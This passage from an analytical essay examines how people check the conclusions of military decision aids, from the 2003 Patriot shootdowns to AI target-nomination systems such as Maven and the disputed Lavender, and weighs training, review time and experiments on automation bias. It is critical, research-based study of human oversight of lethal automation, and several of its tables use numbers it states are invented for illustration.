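Cohen and his coauthors used these ideas in training for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an Army program to build an intelligent assistant for a future attack and scout helicopter. Its interface was more active than the TADMUS displays. Miller writes in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the interface estimated what the crew was trying to do, selected pages and symbols for the screens, and panned and zoomed automatically. It also helped allocate tasks.

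The training taught users to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions were and to vary how they worked with it according to trust, stakes and time. Cohen and colleagues count this among the successful applications of their method, but their chapter gives no results for it. If the software wrongly inferred the crew's intentions and removed a symbol they needed, they might see nothing on the screen to make them suspicious. A course could only partly solve this problem, because the crew would have to learn when to call up the fuller picture without being prompted.

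An aid could help by presenting its conclusion along with that conclusion's weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues were testing a similar idea with teams at the Navy's school in Newport, where they taught leaders to mention missing, unreliable or conflicting evidence in their regular updates. This could make a TAO's updates less likely to spread his own mistake, because subordinates would know what he was unsure of. De Visser, Cohen and colleagues later proposed visual cues that would lead operators to trust a system only as much as was warranted (*A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, 2014).

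The R/M researchers also ran an experiment on automated target recognition, in which software marks possible targets in sensor images, and reported it in *Cognitive aspects of automated target recognition interface design* (1997). In their 1998 chapter, they summarized it in one sentence, writing only that they had explored how the model applied to the design of such aids. The summary doesn't describe the task, participants, conditions or results, so it isn't evidence that the method works with target recognition.

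A later experiment by other researchers suggests what such training would have to overcome. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) studied 12 expert analysts who used target recognition software to look for targets in radar images. When the software's markings were more reliable, the analysts found more of the real targets but also reported more targets that weren't there.

Signal detection theory separates a gain in ability from a greater readiness to call something a target. For example, under the theory's standard assumptions, an analyst who finds 69% of targets with a 16% false alarm rate has the same ability as one who finds 84% with a 31% false alarm rate, but the second requires less evidence to call something a target. Setter and colleagues concluded, with some reservation, that the software's reliability had changed how much evidence the analysts required and not their ability.

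Analysts can reasonably require less evidence of their own when a reliable aid has already marked an object. But they should also have become better at telling targets from other objects, because reliable markings contain more information than unreliable ones. If they did not, the markings may only have made them more willing to call an object a target. This interpretation is tentative because the study had only 12 analysts.

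### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the tracks. Its software classifies each track. Depending on the mode, either the crew decides whether to fire or the system fires unless the crew stops it.

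The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The criteria for this label were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

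The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The battery had also never loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes it was supposed to check, although this would have made no difference if the transponder had no power.

The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air traffic. They had been watching for ballistic missiles when the track appeared, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, killing both British airmen.

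On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, apparently only to prepare for an engagement. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

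### What the crew could have checked

The R/M steps apply most directly to the first shootdown, because its crew made the decision to fire:

| Step | What the crew could have done | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | Noticed that a mistake could kill friendly airmen | Waiting could cost them their radar and perhaps their lives, and the label gave them no reason for doubt |
| Story | Asked what had launched the missile, and from where | Their training covered generic threats, not Iraq's actual weapons |
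| Test | Sent an IFF challenge, which they did, or called the neighboring battery | The transponder was silent, there was no data link, and a relayed call might have taken most of the minute |
| Evaluate | Considered a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, descending to land | Their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms |
| Plan | Set a last moment to fire and watched the track until then | Their training told them to engage early and trust the system |

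The most useful question may have been what had launched the missile. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. The crew could not have been sure of this in the first days, but an attack with no visible attacker should have seemed odd. The question of what launched the missile belongs in the capability slot of the hostile-intent template from the Navy's course. The localization slot would have misled the crew, because a missile that follows radar signals needs no other way to find a radar.

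Waiting was the other promising check, since the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no reason at the time to expect a new label, and if the first one had been right, each second of delay would have brought the missile closer to their radar. By the definition used for the Vincennes, they committed prematurely only if they could safely have waited, and the board's finding doesn't establish whether they could. A crew could have judged the risk much better with the knowledge of conditions that the trust model requires, in this case that the software often reclassified descending aircraft.

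On the Vincennes, checking a console would have shown that the report was mistaken, but in the Patriot case the software itself had mislabeled the track on the crew's screen. The crew could still examine the track's speed, height and course, but the software had based its label on the same flight data, so this was hardly an independent check.

In the second shootdown, the choice of automatic mode gave the crew even less chance to question the software's conclusion. Once the launchers were ready, the system could fire without anyone accepting that conclusion. The last good opportunity to think critically came before the order to ready the launchers, and an officer could use it only if he understood that the order would also release the missiles. Better reasoning about the track would not have helped an officer who misunderstood the state of his weapons.

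### Friendly traffic and false alarms

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that the air defense system as a whole gave crews too little awareness of the situation. It also criticized how crews used Patriot. The system operated largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to decide on each target. But in about 30 days of combat, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

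With so few missiles and so many aircraft, even very good software will produce a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose it recognizes every missile and mistakes only one aircraft sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would label about 13 tracks as missiles, nine correctly and four wrongly, so almost a third of its warnings would be false. The real error rate may have been quite different, and some sorties never came near a battery. Still, a crew who had heard that the software classified 99.99% of aircraft correctly could easily have trusted its warnings too much.

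The board recommended that operators take more part in running a battery and have more control over it, which would require changes to software, displays and training. More control adds risk during a real missile attack, because a crew who stop to examine each warning could let a missile through. Under the trust model, crews could limit that risk by accepting the label quickly during a known missile attack and checking it when many friendly aircraft are flying, provided that they can tell which situation they are in.

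### Hawley's case for deeper training

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defense school at Fort Bliss. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argued that the Army had automated Patriot's functions without properly working out what remained for the operators to do. Its training then relied on routine drills, which prepared crews to follow procedures but not to judge when the system was wrong.

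Their two main recommendations were that the Army reconsider how it divided control between operators and software, and that it train crews to a much higher level of expertise. Hawley thought that such expertise would take long practice on difficult and ambiguous problems, not just extra hours of the same drills. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he added that tests had revealed well before the war that the software tended to misclassify tracks, but the Army had not dealt with the problem in its training.

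Hawley's argument goes further than Cohen's. A 90-minute course can teach operators to ask when an aid is likely to be wrong, but they must also know the aid well enough to answer. Hawley doubted that people could do this just because a system's designers had given them a button to press. Monitoring a machine that is nearly always right is dull and gives operators little practice at the rare decisions that matter. Simulators can provide more practice if their scenarios include tracks that the software has mislabeled.

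Army researchers later developed computer lessons for new Patriot officers and their assistants. They based the lessons on how experts approached complex, poorly defined problems. Their findings suggested that adding the lessons to the existing courses would improve decision-making.

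## People who check targets proposed by machines, 2021–2026

A Patriot crew had about a minute to judge a single software label, possibly with their own lives at stake. Newer software proposes people, vehicles and buildings for attack, and a person must approve or reject each proposal, called a machine target nomination. The reviewer is usually in no danger and can often spend a few more minutes on any one target, but may have hundreds to review in a day.

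### What the reviewer sees

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists its users as the American joint staff, combatant commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but this extrapolates from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

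Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places such as hospitals and schools. The user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack, and watch the result. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that operators approve or reject targets and rank them by priority in a part of the program called the Target Workbench.

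These displays give the reviewer plenty of information about how to hit a target, but may give him much less about why the software chose it. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", though he could see little about why the software had chosen the targets. He is only one man, and he may have been accepting possible targets for further work instead of authorizing strikes. Even so, a commander who sees the target later may assume somebody has already checked it properly.

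American officials give times for the whole process, so it is hard to tell how long the review takes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (2026). Hvylya reports that a targeting team can go from detection to strike within minutes. The review must fit into those minutes, but it could last ten seconds or three minutes.

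CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Manson says that large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised the number of targets the system could process, though not necessarily strike, from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. A former Maven technology chief also told her that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, the judgment that TADMUS tried to improve in officers.

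### The dispute over Lavender

The most specific claim about review time comes from Israel. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the outlets reported that this was mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also reported that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

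The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own orders. The 10% error rate remains an allegation by anonymous sources, although Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats it as fact and leaves out the denial.

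The two accounts conflict over what the software did and how carefully people checked its output. If the database scored people by suspicion, as the officers said, it was proposing targets, whatever the military called it. A rule that analysts must verify each target doesn't show how long they spent doing so. The crew of the Vincennes misidentified an airliner even though they had procedures for checking a track's identity.

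### The American rule on operator training

The current US rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires the armed services to certify that operators have had enough training in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

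This is close to the trust model's requirement that users know when an aid is likely to fail. But the training paragraphs don't require a set number of hours, a test, or practice on cases that the software gets wrong. The directive also requires displays to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give clear feedback on the system's status. It doesn't require them to show evidence that a target might not be hostile, as the TADMUS evidence panel did.

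The rule may not cover target nomination. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that it therefore doesn't cover software that analyzes intelligence and recommends targets. Maven is harder to classify because its users can order a strike from the same screen, but the directive's text seems to support the paper's reading. If that reading is right, a service could field such software without the certification that an operator of a semi-autonomous missile needs.

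The directive was also due for an update by 3 September, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had ordered one within 90 days of 5 June. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The last version dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

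Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision of the directive would weaken human control. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded systems faster, shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. A defense official responded in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop and that the operator is responsible for lawful use. The 2023 text is looser. It calls for "appropriate" judgment and sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

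A Senate committee has proposed putting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The sections of its draft defense bill described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to software that nominates targets. Allied standards use similar words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. None of these phrases sets a minimum review time, so an officer could comply with a 20-second check, and even an hour-long check could be inadequate.

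The Pentagon has few people to put such principles into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports on an October audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The division responsible for the Pentagon's AI principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April.

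### Two hundred nominations a day

Suppose one officer receives 200 nominations a day. At 20 seconds each, he needs about 67 minutes. At three minutes each, he needs 10 hours without a break. With any amount of time in between, he can look closely at some and only glance at the rest:

| Time available | Nominations given three minutes | Nominations given 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 67 minutes | 0 | 200 |
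| 2 hours | 20 | 180 |
| 4 hours | 65 | 135 |
| 8 hours | 155 | 45 |
| 10 hours | 200 | 0 |

An officer with four hours therefore has to choose 65 nominations to question. The quick test from the R/M model can help, but its developers designed it for one track at a time. The reviewer can ask the same three questions as an officer aboard ship, but delay has different consequences. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so spending three minutes examining it seldom endangers anybody, but it leaves less time for the rest of the queue.

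He should spend the time where a check is likely to prevent the most harm. That depends on the chance that the nomination is wrong, the chance that a check would show this, and the number of people a mistaken strike would kill. Here are three nominations with invented numbers:

| Nomination | Chance it is wrong | Chance a three-minute check shows it | Civilians killed if it is wrong | Average deaths prevented by checking |
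|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar on a desert hill | 2% | 80% | 2 | 0.03 |
| Truck in a town | 10% | 40% | 10 | 0.40 |
| House chosen from phone records | 20% | 5% | 15 | 0.15 |

Three minutes of checking would be most useful for the truck. But the house is the most dangerous nomination, because approving it unchecked would kill three civilians on average, compared with one for the truck. Checking the house achieves little because the reviewer can see so little of the evidence. If he used the table only to decide what to skip, he would approve the house without checking it.

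An officer uses the quick test to decide whether to keep thinking or to act. The reviewer usually has a third choice, to withhold approval and ask for better evidence. This won't work for a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but a lack of time is rarely a good reason to approve a target such as a house that has stood in the same place for years.

### Starting from the software's conclusion

The reviewer starts with the software's assessment instead of his own. This could help, since people may find it easier to criticize someone else's conclusion than their own. But he also sees the label before he looks at the object, so he may look mainly for features that fit the label.

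If the software labeled a long truck beside a warehouse as a missile transporter, the reviewer could check the label using the four steps of STEP. He would first ask what must be true if the label is right. The truck must have come from somewhere that stores missiles, and it would probably have a crew and support vehicles nearby. He could test this story against earlier video of the road. If the video showed the truck arriving alone from a timber yard, he would have to decide whether a disguised transporter was more believable than a timber truck. He could also plan for being wrong by asking somebody to watch the site and call off the strike if workers arrived.

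Three minutes might be enough for one or two of these checks. The crystal ball technique would shorten the search, because the reviewer would start by supposing that the label was wrong and asking what else has that shape. It works best when he can see the observations behind the label and look for another explanation of them, which he can't do with only a score of 92%.

When the evidence is hidden, he can still look for information that the software did not use. In the second row of the table, that might be a recent photograph taken from the ground. Looking at the satellite image again would be a weaker check, because the software based its label on that image. The Patriot crew had the same problem with their flight data in 2003.

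### The same mistake in many nominations

Software can repeat the same mistake many times, whereas the officers in the TADMUS studies made separate mistakes about separate tracks. If the software confuses water tankers with fuel tankers, it will do so wherever it finds one, and the reviewer may receive 40 wrong or doubtful nominations in a week.

None of the tankers looks odd when judged alone. Repetition undermines the quick test, because the 40th tanker looks familiar and that can lead an officer to stop thinking. He could become more comfortable with the mistake each time he approves it.

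A better method is to group nominations that have the same basis and examine a few from each group thoroughly. Suppose 40 nominations rest on the tanker label and 30% of them are wrong. If the officer examines five chosen at random, he has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one wrong nomination. The five take 15 minutes, and if he recognizes the mistake, he can hold the other 35. This doesn't help with unrelated errors, and he can't group the nominations unless the software records what they have in common.

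Someone also has to track errors once the system is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials surveyed for the October audit didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects after deployment. The ten projects included tools that identify targets, although some were at an early stage. If nobody monitors the system, reviewers might each reject a few tankers without anyone discovering that the label itself was faulty.

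### Experiments on machine advice about force

Two studies published in 2024 shaped later work. In one, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from people or from AI. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Short courses might therefore make wary beginners overconfident, but the study measured what people already knew, so it doesn't show whether they would.

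Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers decide in a drone simulation whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians. After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images had already disappeared, so the volunteers could not look again, as people reviewing video often can.

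The next step was to test people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from Horowitz and Kahn's research. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. The two samples were demographically similar, which makes the comparison fairer. But the cadets chose an army career, so a difference between the groups could come from the kind of people who join as well as from what the academy teaches them. Few cadets have been in combat, so the comparison can't show how an experienced targeter behaves.

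A larger study suggests the opposite danger, that people will be reluctant to act on the software's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in his blog post *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this reluctance.

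A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine), but warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

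This evidence is important because the participants and the interface were much closer to real targeting than students with simulated drones are. The pattern is also encouraging because participants were most doubtful where a mistake would be most serious, as the quick test recommends, although the abstract doesn't mention any training in critical thinking.

But an officer can trust software less than he trusts a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose he approves 90% of strikes proposed by people and 80% of those proposed by software, when only 60% of each are justified. The experiment would show aversion to the software, although he approved far too many of its proposals. Researchers can detect this only if they know which proposals are right, as Holbrook and colleagues did.

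The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose officers review 100 nominations, 80 of them correct. Without explanations, they might approve 48 correct nominations and six wrong ones. With explanations, they might approve 64 correct ones and ten wrong ones. Their aversion would have shrunk and they would hit more genuine targets, but they would also make four more wrongful strikes. An explanation is useful for checking only if it raises the approval rate for correct nominations more than the rate for wrong ones, and preferably it lowers the rate for wrong ones. An explanation that gives only the reasons for a strike is less likely to do this than one that also gives the reasons against it.

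The two groups of findings are compatible. Holbrook's volunteers had only a poor memory of a blurred sequence of images to go on, whereas the Israeli participants had a scenario with stated consequences and, in some cases, detailed evidence. People may defer to a machine when they are unsure of their own perception and resist it when they have to take responsibility for a deadly choice. A reviewer watching unclear video at the end of a long shift, with a distant commander responsible for the strike, may be more like Holbrook's volunteers.

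### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it.

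People in the three groups that faced an obstacle accepted wrong advice less often than people who had only an explanation. The obstacles did not eliminate the problem, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. The results support trying such obstacles in a targeting system, but they come from a low-stakes task about food and do not show how well the obstacles would work there.

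Holbrook's volunteers decided first and still gave way to the advice, so deciding first has limits. The prompt may work better if the person also records his reasons, because he then has something definite to weigh against the advice. Hiding the advice is also hard in a nomination system, because an officer who receives a picture without a label still knows that the software chose it. One remedy is to mix in objects that the software did not choose, along with a few wrong nominations that the trainers know about. This would also show each officer how many errors he misses, giving him the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition.

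A forced wait of 30 seconds would add 100 minutes to the day of an officer who reviews 200 nominations, and he would probably resent it on the easy ones. It makes more sense to use the prompt only for the nominations that the quick test picks out. But if the reviewer decides which ones to question, he may skip the prompt in the cases where the software has misled him. Also using the prompt on a few others chosen at random would give some protection.

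### Whether training can be enough

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The paper concludes that over-reliance is mainly a matter of human factors and training. If so, the services can address it without waiting for better software. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Military Times that service members must learn a system's limitations and recognize when they should not leave a decision to it.

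The review by Lyell and Coiera is consistent with better software leading to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors of software that is right 90% of the time, but only a tenth of the errors of software that is right 99% of the time. With the better software, the mistakes they miss fall from 5% of nominations to 0.9%. The danger is that a commander who sees so few mistakes will increase the number of nominations until there are as many mistakes as before, and that his reviewers will have lost the habit of looking for them.

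Supporters can also argue that the software gives people more time for analysis. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the program behind the system. He recalled that before such tools existed, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not accuracy.

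Those staffing figures suggest the opposite. In exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they supplied as much analysis time as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty full-time analysts would supply a third of that. The comparison is rough, because Cukor was not describing the 2003 team and many of its members will have had other jobs. But it shows that saving time doesn't lead to more careful review if the armed forces use the savings to cut staff.

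A well-staffed team can handle a large number of nominations. If 20 people divided 1,000 nominations equally, each could spend three minutes on every one and finish in two and a half hours. With 5,000 nominations, the same review would take each person twelve and a half hours. Spending only 20 seconds on each would shorten that to 83 minutes, so a team under pressure might drift toward faster reviews.

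The second objection is that training can't reveal evidence that the system hides. The officer with 200 nominations shows how the two problems interact. Suppose 20 of his nominations are wrong, he picks the ones to question well enough that a fifth of those are wrong, and his 20-second glances catch nothing:

| Situation | Given three minutes | Wrong ones among them | Chance of noticing each | Wrong nominations caught, of 20 |
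|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four hours | 65 | 13 | 60% | 7.8 |
| Trained, four hours | 65 | 13 | 80% | 10.4 |
| Trained, two hours | 20 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Trained, four hours, evidence hidden | 65 | 13 | 5% | 0.7 |

The numbers are invented, and the assumed effect of training is generous compared with the results of the TADMUS trials. Training is worthwhile in this example, but the harm from halving the officer's time outweighs the benefit of training, and hiding the evidence makes his skill almost useless. The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change which nominations he questions. If it made him much better at choosing them, it could make up for some of the lost time.

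Critics of current practice add that a reviewer can question only what he is shown. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias from what it calls the triage trap. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the workflow narrows his choices before he realizes there was a choice. An officer using STEP might notice that a truck doesn't look like a missile transporter, but he would have no reason to ask about a more important launcher that the software ranked too low to appear, or about leaving the whole street alone. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that AI moves parts of the judgment into the system even when a person keeps the final decision.

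The War on the Rocks article attributes this more to institutions than to software, because doctrine and evaluation determine whether officers treat judgment as a duty or as an obstacle. This is persuasive, since an officer whose superiors count his approvals per hour has a reason to hurry that training cannot remove. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Neither argument shows that review must fail, because commanders can set a slower pace for targets that will still be there the next day.

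Results from actual strikes are scarce and hard to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. In a version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he adds that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. The rise alone doesn't prove that the software caused it, because commanders may have ordered more strikes or worked under looser rules in the same period. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know which strikes began with a machine nomination, how long reviewers spent on each nomination, and how many they rejected.
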